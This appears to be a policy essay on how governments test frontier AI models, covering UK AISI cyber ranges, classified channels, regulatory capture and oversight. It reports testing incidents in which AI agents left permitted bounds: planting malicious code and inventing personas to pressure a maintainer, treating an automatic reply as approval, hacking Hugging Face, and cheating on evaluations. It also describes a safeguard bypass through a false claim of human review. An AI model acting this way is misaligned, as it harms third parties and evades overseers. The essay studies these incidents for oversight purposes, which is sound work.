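UK AISI measures hacking ability partly with cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model tries to break into without human help. Its main range for early 2026, The Last Ones, imitates a company network of about 20 machines. UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete all 32 steps. According to UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range, in three of ten attempts. Its scores were still rising when it reached the testers' computing limit,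 so they probably understate its ability.

A few weeks later the best result had doubled, Help Net Security reported in *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. UK AISI and the security company SpecterOps then spent five months building Zero Energy, a much harder range.

| Range | Design | Published results |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Company network with a route built in and no defences | Mythos Preview finished 3 of 10 attempts in April 2026; the best result in May was 6 of 10 |
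| Cooling Tower | Seven-step attack on an industrial control system | Mythos Preview failed in April; the best result in May was 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | Hardened company network with no route built in | GPT-6.2 Astra finished 12 of 12; GPT-6 Astra finished all 11 runs that weren't cut short; GPT-5.6 Sol finished none |

In Zero Energy, the models started on a machine connected to the network but had no passwords. UK AISI told them only what to steal, a scrambled form of an administrator's password that an intruder can reuse. The two Astra models formed theories about the network, tested them and built their own tools. A typical successful run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429.

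Some parts of the test were too easy. A router error let the models reach internal servers that should have been harder to reach. UK AISI had also turned off a Windows feature that protects passwords, nobody was watching the network for intruders, and OpenAI's safeguards were off. Peter Haigh, deputy technology chief at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

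Even so, officials had evidence of the Astra models' hacking ability that didn't come from OpenAI. The company had already rated both models "critical" on its own hacking scale, and UK AISI's finding supports that rating, according to CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*.

### The July runs

Officials also learned about AI behaviour by accident. In July UK AISI compared an old range with a new one, using 122 runs across seven models. It left internet access on so the models could download tools, and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. On the morning of 28 July its security team noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from.

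UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in ten runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the worst case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project, then invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. UK AISI found no resulting harm and had stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert.

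By these counts, Mythos 5 went out of bounds in nine of its 43 runs (about 21 per cent) and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35 (about 3 per cent). The gap may be misleading, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used. UK AISI's mistakes also contributed. In some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the task without leaving the permitted area, and nobody had told the agents how they could use the internet.

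The behaviour had begun on 25 July, three days before UK AISI noticed it. But the record belonged to the government, and the developers had to learn about the behaviour from it. OpenAI later published its own account of its model's two actions and attributed the findings to UK AISI.

### A second opinion on GPT-6 Astra

UK AISI then used a simulated internet to check whether newer models would do the same. It tested GPT-6 Astra before release, again with OpenAI's hacking filters off. The model completed an attack on software outside the permitted area in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

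GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission first and received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when its written reasoning showed that it suspected the reply was automatic. After UK AISI rewrote the instructions to limit the model to a list of local systems, the model still occasionally completed an attack. The main doubt is whether the model realised it was in a simulation and behaved differently as a result.

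A reader who saw only the other published test could have reached the opposite conclusion. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* describes a simulation of 54,218 tasks, apparently OpenAI's own, in which reviewers flagged 34 serious cases of misbehaviour by GPT-6 Astra and 73 by GPT-5.6 Sol. The newer model misbehaved about half as often in that simulation but nearly five times as often in UK AISI's test. Both results can be right, because a model may behave better across ordinary work and worse when given a hard target and a tempting way around it. An outside tester is useful because it can test situations the developer didn't choose.

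UK AISI has not said that any of this testing used classified material.

### Models that nobody has to hand over

Governments can test an open-weight model without its developer's consent. In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation comparing three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with American models on 19 sets of tasks. When testers used a common method of bypassing safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were also 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted for them to find.

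CAISI has since evaluated DeepSeek V4, as Horizon notes, in addition to GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3.

Officials can learn about closed models indirectly from these evaluations, which show how far behind the open models are. UK AISI found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. The results came from 70 narrow tasks and from the ranges, where the open models lagged further, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

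Using a similar estimate, Haigh predicted that open models would match Astra's hacking ability during 2027. He could make that forecast without any company telling him its plans. But it assumes that the gap between open and closed models will hold, and UK AISI has warned that its study can't show whether open models will repeat the latest jumps by closed ones.

Open models also let researchers study the effect of training choices. In October UK AISI published tests of open-weight biology models whose developers had removed dangerous material from the training data. The filtering worked, though extra training could undo it. Researchers cannot run such tests on a closed model unless its developer cooperates.

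### What testers still have to be given

UK AISI depends on the goodwill of American developers for its results on their models. It can switch off a developer's hacking filters because it is, in its own words, "a trusted testing partner", but the developer could withdraw that privilege.

Developers also control the timing. UK AISI tested a version of GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, and OpenAI launched the model in the middle of the month, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. To fit twelve runs of about 15 hours each into four days, UK AISI must have run several at once. It could measure the model before the public had it, but had very little time to act on the result. The American window of up to 30 days is longer, though the company still decides when it starts.

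Another government can interfere as well, as the White House reportedly did by asking for American officials to test new models first.

None of this testing covers how a company trained a model or what it is training now, but a law could require more. One option that Mitch and colleagues compared was a set of government-enforced security standards. Developers of high-risk models would have to register them and report incidents, and government hackers would test the developers' defences. They rated this option high for security and likely compliance, but worst for the burden on industry. They were studying protection from theft, but officials could use the same legal powers to learn about capabilities. No part of the scheme depends on secrecy, though the companies would still write most of the reports.

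### Predicting the next model

Testing hasn't made officials good at forecasting. UK AISI expected no model released in 2026 to solve Zero Energy, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer," its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, told The Guardian.

In December 2025 the British government's science department estimated in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* that the length of some hacking tasks AI could do unaided was doubling roughly every eight months. By May UK AISI had found that the pace was faster, and it kept raising its forecasts during the year. It also said in May that its evidence couldn't show how the rate of progress would change.

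Those forecasts came from people who had early access to leading models and a good record of past scores, but no evidence about models still in training. OpenAI's researchers, who could watch GPT-6 Astra improve, had a much better basis for predicting what it would do in September, although nobody has published their forecasts for comparison. A cleared employee could pass such evidence to an agency, but only with the company's permission, since a clearance gives no right to share an employer's secrets.

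### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. The agents' models included a pre-release model stronger than GPT-5.6 Sol. Hugging Face counted more than 17,600 hacking actions between 9 and 13 July, according to the Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack* (2026).

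*OpenAI Agent Hacked Hugging Face for Days Before Being Detected* (Paganini, 2026) cites a Reuters investigation which found that OpenAI learned its own agents were responsible only after somebody had alerted the FBI and Hugging Face had contained the intrusion. The agents had gone undetected for over a week. Hugging Face probably alerted the FBI, since it was the victim and had already found the break-in, but the published accounts don't confirm this or say when the FBI was alerted.

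At that point officials knew of a crime but not, as far as the public record shows, who had committed it. Hugging Face didn't know either when it announced the attack. OpenAI confirmed its part to Hugging Face about ten days after the intrusion, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. OpenAI told the public on 21 July. By 23 July the White House was monitoring the incident, according to Revell (2026), in *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face*. OpenAI may have told officials privately a little earlier. Either way, officials probably learned who the attacker was from OpenAI, and none of these accounts reports that an intelligence agency found out first.

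Congress was further behind. When the House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, for a briefing on 31 July, they relied on the company's public statement to describe what had happened.

Classified channels were badly suited to this case. American intelligence agencies face tight legal limits on collecting information about American companies, so they are much more likely to notice an accident at a Chinese developer than one at OpenAI. Cleared staff could have warned the government only about dangers they knew of. The voluntary review of new models covers versions close to launch, but this danger arose while the company was still testing.

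Much of the record still comes from OpenAI, which published a technical report in August. OpenAI (2026) says it worked with the security company CrowdStrike and two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to check its understanding. Those reviewers are independent, but much of the evidence they needed was inside OpenAI. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) states in a heading that the guardrails on its public products would have caught the attack. An outsider would need access to both the guardrails and the agents' logs to check that claim.

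Months later an independent researcher in Germany, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, found that OpenAI's agents had hijacked two Hugging Face accounts and probed the site as early as 13 May. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*, researchers told Reuters that this seemed to go beyond what OpenAI had described in August, while OpenAI said it had disclosed the 13 May event. OpenAI acknowledged some other incidents only after outsiders had reported them. So far the best independent evidence has come from Hugging Face's logs and Wiedermann-Moeller's research rather than from any government.

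### Secret knowledge, access and skill

The case for classified channels is that agencies know things companies don't. The NNSA's nuclear-related tests of Claude are the clearest example. The NSA may know about software flaws that nobody else has found, and can test whether a model finds them too. Intelligence agencies are also the only likely source of information about unreleased work at Chinese laboratories. NSPM-11 put the Director of National Intelligence in charge of setting priorities for collecting and analysing intelligence on foreign AI.

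The NCSC contributed knowledge to Zero Energy that no developer has, because it sees how British organisations actually defend their networks. UK AISI could show what the models did to a simulated network. Haigh, of the NCSC, could add that many real networks may be less well protected. He concluded that the newest models could, and perhaps probably would, break into some of them unaided. Officials needed the agency's knowledge to reach this conclusion, but they did not need to keep it secret, and Haigh published it.

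For hacking, I think access and skill explain most of the gain that outsiders can see. The NCSC reviewed Zero Energy's design and found no complete route to the target, yet both Astra models found one. UK AISI learned this because it had the models early, with their filters off, and had staff who could build a realistic test. In July UK AISI reported cheating by models in all of its hacking evaluations, so testers also need the skill to examine what a model did and not just its score. In the US, CAISI's work with Anthropic showed that people could get past a model's safeguards by claiming that a human had already reviewed a request, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026). Anthropic fixed the weakness.

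Governments struggle to hire people with this skill. Collin Burns, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, gave up his Anthropic shares to become CAISI's director. White House officials still forced him out after four days over his links to the company, a problem that a clearance would not have solved.

But the public record is biased towards this view. UK AISI can publish its successes, while an agency that learned something crucial from a classified test might never be able to say so. There may be other cases like the nuclear tests, in biology or hacking, that outsiders haven't heard of.

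### What evidence would separate them?

Officials could compare the NSA's benchmark with open tests of the same models. If UK AISI's ranges rank ten models in the same order as the benchmark and identify the same ones as dangerous, officials learn little from the secret tasks. The tasks might still be worth having, because developers can't train on them. If the benchmark catches a dangerous model that the open tests miss, and the reason is a technique that only the NSA knows, that would be strong evidence for the classified channel.

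Forecasts would test what the channels reveal about the pace of progress. Before each major release, three groups could record their predictions of the model's scores. The first would have only public information, the second would also have early access to the model's predecessors and unclassified test results, and the third would have all of that plus classified briefings. If the second group clearly beats the first, access helps. If the third does no better than the second, the briefings aren't improving the forecasts. The groups would need similar skill, and it would take perhaps a dozen releases to tell a real difference from luck.

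Agencies could also record when and how they first learned of each serious incident at a developer, with sources such as the company, a victim, an outside researcher, a government test or intelligence. On the public evidence, officials would list a victim as the source for the Hugging Face attack, the company as the source for its cause, and a government test as the source for UK AISI's July runs.

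## Do classified channels deepen a closed relationship?

Hugging Face told the public about the July attack because it was the victim. A classified test usually has no victim who could speak up. If an agency and a developer handle one badly, they may be the only ones who know, and each may come to depend on the other's silence.

Economists call the general danger regulatory capture. George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries tend to get the regulation they want, often because it keeps competitors out. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss set a stricter test in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), under which a critic has to show both that policy moved away from the public interest and that the industry's efforts moved it. Industry support alone doesn't meet this test, since a policy that companies like may also be good for everyone else.

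Nobody has shown capture by that test in AI. Public evidence shows that a few large developers saw the rules first, that people move between agencies and companies, and that companies have strong reasons to please officials. There is much less evidence that officials have adopted the companies' assumptions or hidden their failures.

### Who helped to write the rules

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google commented on a draft of the August framework, and officials reportedly accepted their request to exempt A/B tests. Gold (2026), in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*, reports that smaller and open-source companies were generally not part of those conversations. On 9 September, 28 groups ranging from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the consumer group Public Citizen sent President Trump a letter asking him to publish the framework. Americans for Responsible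 Innovation (2026) and the other signatories warned that showing it only to the largest companies could "enable regulatory capture" and entrench those companies' models.

A developer that knows the rules early can plan a launch around them. RUSI argues that early-access status could also protect a developer from competitors and help it win government contracts. Some makers of open models told Nolan they feared that customers would gradually move to "government-approved" closed ones. Classified work is also harder for small companies to enter. Anthropic waited 18 months for its Top Secret facility clearance, longer than a start-up with a year's funding could wait.

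But being left out has advantages. If two companies finish equally good models on the same day, the reviewed one may launch a month later. Nolan noted that the exclusion could help companies trying to catch up, because they face fewer obstacles. The framework also states that nothing in it restricts open models after release, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026).

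The exemption for open-weight models also counts against the view that the large developers dictated the terms. The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* pointed out that the exemption was a setback for Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had called for mandatory reviews of both open and closed models. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had defended open models, so officials could not have satisfied every large company.

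The pattern has continued in public. On 3 December officials met SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic to discuss the safety accord the companies had signed in September. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported that the companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. They will coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* (2026). Customers may eventually expect every developer to meet standards that these six companies worked out with the White House.

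The unequal access is well documented, but there is little public evidence that it has damaged competition. No small developer has publicly shown that it lost a customer or a contract because of the framework.

### People who change sides

Former officials now hold senior positions at both OpenAI and Anthropic. The table lists some of the best-known moves.

| Person | In government | At the company | When |
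|---|---|---|---|
| Paul Nakasone | Director of the NSA | OpenAI's board | June 2024 |
| Elizabeth Kelly | First director of the AI Safety Institute | Anthropic, work on beneficial uses of AI | 2025 |
| Tarun Chhabra | National Security Council official for technology | Anthropic, national security policy | 2025 |
| Aristedes Mahairas | Nearly 24 years at the FBI | OpenAI's head of corporate security | August 2025 |
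| David Cohen | Twice deputy director of the CIA | Anthropic's national security advisory council | 2025 |
| Chris Liddell | Deputy White House chief of staff | Anthropic's board | February 2026 |
| Dean Ball | White House adviser on AI | OpenAI, head of a policy team | July 2026 |

*AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a Financial Times investigation which found that OpenAI had also hired from the CIA and that Anthropic had recruited intelligence staff to watch for risks among its own employees. *Anthropic brings on policy heavyweight from Trump's first term* (Washington Examiner, 2026) reported Liddell's appointment. Ball was a main author of Trump's AI Action Plan, according to The Next Web (2026).

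People also move from companies into government roles. In June 2025 the Army Reserve commissioned executives from Meta, OpenAI and Palantir as lieutenant colonels to advise it on technology. CAISI briefly had a director who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic.

Many of these hires have an innocent explanation. A company that fears foreign spies needs people who know how spies work, and Anthropic told investors that it expects more people to apply for jobs under false identities. Former officials must keep government secrets from their new employers, but they know which office makes a decision and how its staff think. With a new sponsor, they can often regain access to classified information quickly.

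Dardari (2026), writing for the Revolving Door Project, a campaign group, says in *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials* that hiring former officials helps the industry get everything from lax regulation to lucrative contracts. Research on other industries gives this view some support. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018) that American patent examiners granted more patents to the law firms that later hired them.

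Ed deHaan and colleagues found nearly the opposite in *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (2015). They followed more than 300 lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices financial markets. Those who later joined private law firms had generally been tougher in enforcement, perhaps to show their skill, although the pattern was less reassuring for lawyers based in Washington. An NSA tester who hopes to work for a developer might go easy on its model, or might try to impress the company by breaking it.

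Connections can also backfire. Varnham O'Regan reports in *As Tech Leaders Flatter Trump, Anthropic Takes a Cooler Approach* that Anthropic's hiring of former Biden staff annoyed Trump officials working on AI. The moves are on the public record, but no published evidence shows that any of them changed a test result, a threshold or a classified briefing.

### Do officials start to think like the companies?

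Regulators can come to share an industry's view of the world without a bribe or a job offer. The law professor James Kwak, writing in Carpenter and Moss's book, called this "cultural capture" and thought it more likely when regulators identify with the people they regulate, admire them or see them often. Officials who deal with AI developers may do all three, and classification excludes some of the people who might contradict what they hear. For example, a university researcher without a clearance can't point out that a secret briefing rests on a bad assumption.

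Governments with few experts of their own are probably more vulnerable. In June Saif Khan, a former Biden technology adviser, said that Trump's officials had done "no hiring of experts" for model reviews and were running an "opaque, almost vibes-based system", PYMNTS reported.

But the public record doesn't show that officials have simply adopted the companies' opinions. In September Amodei published an essay calling for regulation and slower development, and the heads of OpenAI and SpaceX quickly backed him. Trump called fears about AI "a hoax" and rejected new rules, according to NDTV Profit's *Trump Advisers Meet With Anthropic Executive Over AI Safety*. Officials and developers agree that the United States must stay ahead of China, but politicians were worried about China long before they met AI companies. To show that briefings create shared assumptions, a researcher would need to compare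 officials' views before and after briefings with those of similar officials who had none. Nobody has published such a comparison.

### Keeping each other's failures quiet

Secrecy can help hide bad news in defence contracting. In 1988 the US Navy hired McDonnell Douglas and General Dynamics to build the A-12, a stealth attack aircraft, in a special access program that few people could see. In April 1990 Defense Secretary Dick Cheney reviewed the project and told Congress it was in reasonable shape. Weeks later the contractors admitted that they would far exceed the agreed price and miss the date for the first flight. A Navy inquiry found that managers had received warnings but sent their superiors overly optimistic reports. Cheney cancelled the aircraft in January 1991, after the government had spent billions of dollars.

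Open projects also run late and over budget, so secrecy was not the only cause. But the contractors wanted to keep the work, the Navy managers wanted to keep the aircraft, and the extra restrictions left fewer people involved who had neither motive.

An AI developer and an agency could both have an interest in keeping their mistakes secret. Suppose the NSA tests a model and judges it safe, and criminals then use it to break into a hospital's computers. The company and the agency would both prefer that nobody learned their tests had missed the danger. If both sets of results are classified, neither has to explain the failure.

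There is no public case in AI of officials using secrecy to hide a particular company's mistake. The closest is the reported instruction to CAISI to stop publishing its reviews, but the published accounts don't show that this was the aim. In late July campaigners asked for an independent investigation of the Hugging Face breach, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *White House to Keep AI Regulatory Framework Secret*. Independence matters because an agency that depends on OpenAI's models would be an awkward choice to lead the investigation. Officials have an incentive to stay quiet about such mistakes, and a successful cover-up would leave little evidence.

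### The telephone companies and the NSA

In one well-documented case, American companies and a security agency kept a secret together for years. Since 1978, Congress had required intelligence agencies to get orders from a special court before tapping most calls inside the United States. On 4 October 2001, three weeks after the September 11 attacks, President George W. Bush secretly told the NSA to bypass that court. The agency could now collect international calls and emails it suspected were linked to terrorism, along with bulk records of who had contacted whom.

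The NSA needed telephone and internet companies for this because they owned the cables and switches. Much of what outsiders know about the companies' part comes from a 2009 draft report by the NSA Office of the Inspector General, which Edward Snowden leaked in 2013. The report identifies the companies only by letters. According to The Week's *3008 Selectors*, NSA staff added phone numbers and email addresses to the companies' collection lists and removed them, and none of the collection took place at the agency's own field sites. *3008 Selectors* guesses that Company A was AT&T and Company B was Verizon. The group of companies grew over time. The digital rights group EFF dates the NSA's first letter to Company E to 26 February 2002.

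The companies received regular letters assuring them that the President had authorised the work and that the Attorney General had found it lawful. In 2007 the Senate intelligence committee revealed that one letter, covering less than 60 days, named the White House counsel instead of the Attorney General. Justice Department leaders had refused to approve the programme in March 2004 because they thought part of it had no legal basis. If a company lawyer had noticed the different name, the only people they could have asked about it were the ones who wanted the data.

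One company, Qwest, is known to have refused. The lawyer for its former chief executive said in 2006 that his client had turned the NSA down because the agency had no warrant.

Secrecy also weakened the checks inside the government. A single Justice Department lawyer, John Yoo, wrote the first legal opinions. TheBlaze's *Classified Report Reveals How a Government Lawyer Discovered a Secret NSA Surveillance* (2015) reported that the department's senior intelligence lawyer had to work out for himself that the programme existed, after noticing "strange, unattributed" language in a document. In July 2003 Senator Jay Rockefeller, one of the few members of Congress briefed on the programme, told Vice President Cheney in a handwritten letter that he couldn't evaluate it without help from technical or legal experts, whom he wasn't allowed to consult.

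The New York Times exposed the programme in December 2005, after holding the story for about a year at the government's request. Within months a retired AT&T technician, Mark Klein, described a secret room in San Francisco where the company copied internet traffic for the NSA. Customers filed dozens of lawsuits. The government intervened in the case against AT&T, arguing that the lawsuit would expose state secrets.

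Congress settled the matter in July 2008 with the FISA Amendments Act. The act gave the special court a role in approving the rules for this kind of surveillance, but required judges to dismiss a lawsuit if the Attorney General certified that the company had received written assurances. A judge dismissed the main cases in 2009, ending the outsiders' best chance to question the companies under oath.

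Congress also ordered the agencies' inspectors general to review the programme, including the private companies' part in it (PSP IG Group, *Unclassified Report On The President's Surveillance Program*). They interviewed more than 200 people, but several former senior officials, including Yoo, refused to take part, according to Democracy Now!'s *Gov't Report* (2009). The privacy group EPIC highlighted the finding that weak oversight had made the programme less effective (*Inspector Generals Release Report on President's Surveillance Program*, 2009). The full classified report stayed secret until a New York Times lawsuit led to the release of a redacted version, according to an announcement by the Justice Department's inspector general (DOJ OIG).

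### Where the comparison fails

The telephone companies gave the NSA other people's information, whereas an AI developer that submits a model for testing hands over its own product, and no customer's privacy is necessarily at stake. Testing a model with its owner's permission is also legal, while the surveillance bypassed the statute Congress had written to govern it. The cases would look much more alike if an agency secretly asked a developer for users' conversations with a chatbot. There is no public evidence of such a programme at an AI company.

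Anyone can also buy access to a released AI model and test it, whereas outsiders could never examine a telephone exchange that way. AI employees speak more freely too. CBS News reported that more than 1,000 of them signed a public statement in July asking for international tools to slow automated AI development. The public learned what AT&T was doing only through a leak and a retired technician.

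The lesson about incentives carries over better. Neither the companies nor the agency had a reason to tell the public, and Congress later protected the companies that had cooperated. Developers have no comparable immunity for what they do in classified channels, so their lawyers have good reason to ask an agency to state its legal authority in writing. But Congress may again protect a company that accepts a doubtful assurance from the White House.

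### Telling officials what they want to hear

In the telephone case the government mostly wanted cooperation. With AI, the government also controls things developers badly want, including contracts, approval for customers and relief from export controls. A person familiar with the discussions told Axios that the framework relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces".

Anthropic is one example. Its executive Tom Brown led the talks that ended the June export controls. In September he spoke alongside Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at a technology summit and made a point of praising Trump's support for data centres. Lutnick said the company had "gotten religion". Days later Amodei published the essay that provoked Trump's "hoax" remark, so the company was still making its main public argument despite its friendlier manner.

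It is harder to know what companies say in private. An executive who has heard the President dismiss AI risks might leave a worrying result out of a briefing, or present it as a threat from China, which officials are more willing to hear about. People familiar with the matter told the reporters that Lutnick also wanted to counter negative messages about AI before the November elections.

At the December meeting, the White House said that companies and officials had "reiterated the government's assessment" that recent AI discoveries about encryption posed no "immediate and widespread threat". The assessment may well be right, but Anthropic had made one of those discoveries, and the White House's statement doesn't show whether the company would have chosen the same words.

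RUSI thinks developers are weaker because each bargains alone. A shared standard for government access would give companies something to cite when they refuse, though it would not remove the pressure. Without one, a company that officials have just labelled a supply-chain risk has little power to turn down the next "voluntary" request.

Public flattery and fear of retaliation are easy to document. It is plausible that companies have changed what they tell agencies about their models, but nobody outside the briefings has the evidence to test this.

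### Why the relationship may be less closed than it looks

Competition leads AI developers to expose flaws in each other's products, but it does less to expose their classified work. Researchers at Amazon found the flaw in Claude Fable 5, even though Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models and published the results. But a rival can't see another company's classified results, and its own cleared staff can't reveal theirs. The telephone companies competed too, and the public still didn't learn of Qwest's refusal for more than four years. In September OpenAI's policy chief said the company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. Such talks may make AI safer, but they also give each company more reason to be tactful about the others.

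Another reply is that the government isn't a single body. The NSA, CAISI, the Energy Department and the Treasury have different jobs, and their officials disagree with each other. In June people involved told reporters that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross were clashing over who should lead the response to AI, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). Such disputes produce leaks, which make a lasting conspiracy harder. Yet the Justice Department's leaders threatened to resign over the surveillance programme in March 2004, and it stayed secret for another 21 months. Rival agencies are a much better check when one of them is allowed to publish.

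Defenders of the developers can also point to system cards and incident reports. Nolan reported that by August Meta had become the third large developer, after OpenAI and Anthropic, to disclose that one of its models had broken into another company's systems during testing. The telephone companies published nothing comparable about the NSA. The developers' disclosures are the strongest evidence against a general habit of concealment. But the developers choose what to include, and the disclosures describe what models did, not what officials asked for, advised or threatened.

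A hostile relationship between a government and an AI developer can still be a closed one, because officials can hold influence over a company through fear as well as friendship. The most obvious evidence against a closed relationship is that the two sides keep fighting in public. The Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic, Anthropic sued, and the Commerce Department forced the company to withdraw its best models. But the Pentagon dispute became public because it concerned contract terms that weren't secret, and because Anthropic could afford to go to court. A smaller developer with one government customer and a classified test result might say nothing.

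## How could outsiders check a classified channel?

A developer and an agency usually break no rule by keeping a bad test result to themselves, so an effective check can't depend on either of them choosing to disclose it. Someone else needs a right to see the evidence, and someone, perhaps a different person, must be free to tell the public about it. Reformers have suggested several ways to arrange this, and governments have tried most of them on other kinds of secrets.

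### Summaries of secret tests

Congress could make an agency publish a short unclassified account of its classified tests. It already requires something similar for nuclear power plants. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission sends mock attackers against privately owned plants, and keeps their tactics and the weaknesses they find secret. Under a 2005 law, it reports the results to Congress each year in a classified version and an unclassified one. The unclassified version includes the number of exercises and how the guards did overall, but not which plants failed.

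The NSA could similarly report how many AI models passed its threshold for hacking ability each year, without revealing any of its tasks. If 3 of 15 models passed one year and 12 of 15 the next, the public would learn that hacking ability was rising quickly, provided that the threshold hadn't changed. The agency would therefore also have to disclose any change to the threshold.

The main weakness of a public summary is that the agency writes it and may leave out doubts, as the 2002 public paper on Iraq's weapons did. Companies could publish their own figures as a cross-check. After Edward Snowden's leaks, the Justice Department let internet companies disclose how many secret surveillance demands they had received, in broad bands such as 0 to 499, and Congress wrote the practice into law in 2015. Twitter sued for the right to publish exact numbers and lost on appeal in 2023. Developers could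 report the number of classified findings about their models in similar bands. But there are so few developers that readers would learn little from a wide band, and a narrow one might reveal whose model had failed.

### Reports to Congress

Under President Biden's 2024 memorandum, the testers' main reports went to the President. Congress could instead pass a law that names the committees entitled to a report and sets a deadline, as it has done for covert action by the CIA. Members would then receive the findings without having to know what to ask for.

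Members of the congressional intelligence committees who examined a classified channel would struggle to tell anyone else what they found. Under House and Senate rules, the committees can vote to release classified information, and if the President objects, the full chamber can overrule him. In January 2018, Republicans on the House committee voted to release a memo criticising the FBI's surveillance of a former Trump adviser. President Trump allowed it, but he held up the Democrats' reply for about two weeks and released it with redactions. The power is most useful to a majority that agrees with the President about what to release.

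Some House members are also trying an informal route. In November, a cross-party group started an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). When an AI system malfunctions, caucus members plan to call their contacts in industry, government and the intelligence agencies and tell Congress what happened. This could be quick, but their contacts don't have to answer.

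### Britain's cleared committee

In Britain, legislators on the Intelligence and Security Committee routinely see secrets and publish reports about them. Parliament created the committee in 1994 and strengthened it in 2013. The prime minister nominates its members after consulting the leader of the opposition, Parliament appoints them, and they choose their own chair. The members don't go through ordinary vetting, but the Official Secrets Act binds them for life. When they remove a secret from a report, they print asterisks in its place so readers can see where something is missing.

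The committee has found things that ministers would not have disclosed themselves. In 2018 it reported 232 cases in which British personnel had kept supplying questions or intelligence to allies after they knew or suspected that those allies were mistreating a prisoner. But the committee ended its inquiry early because the government had refused to let it question some of the officers involved.

Ministers also influence when the public sees the committee's findings. The committee sent its report on Russian interference to Prime Minister Boris Johnson in October 2019, and he did not clear it before the December election. The committee dissolves with each Parliament, so the report could not be published until new members were appointed. They published it in July 2020. That month, the Conservatives expelled Julian Lewis from their parliamentary party after he used opposition votes to beat Johnson's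 preferred candidate for committee chair.

For AI, the committee's remit is a bigger problem. It has traditionally covered the intelligence agencies and parts of the Defence Ministry, the Home Office and the Cabinet Office, but not the science department that runs UK AISI. Members could ask GCHQ what it contributes to a test of a frontier model, but they have no similar right to question the institute that runs the test.

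### Cleared experts

A panel of outside experts with clearances could read the classified evidence and publish its judgment. The Federation of American Scientists has proposed this for the NSA's benchmark, and the 1996 encryption panel showed that such a group can reach a clear public conclusion.

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board had the harder task of checking a claim that an agency had made in its own defence. After Snowden's leaks, officials credited NSA surveillance with helping to stop more than 50 terrorist plots. The board's members read the classified case files and reported in January 2014 finding no threat to the United States in which the bulk collection of phone records had made a concrete difference to an investigation. Six months later they judged another NSA programme valuable, so they were not simply hostile to the agency. Congress ended the bulk collection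 in 2015. A similar panel could test an official's claim about secret evidence of rapid AI progress by reading that evidence.

A government can also easily disable such a panel. In January 2025 President Trump removed the board's three Democratic members, which left it with too few people to issue reports.

### Inspectors general

An agency's inspector general could check a classified channel, since the office already has cleared staff and reports to Congress as well as to the agency's head. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general examined the FBI's applications to wiretap a former Trump adviser and found 17 significant errors or omissions. A secret court had approved the surveillance four times after hearing only the government's side. A classified AI test also has no opposing side, so a similar audit could find mistakes that neither the NSA nor the developer had reported.

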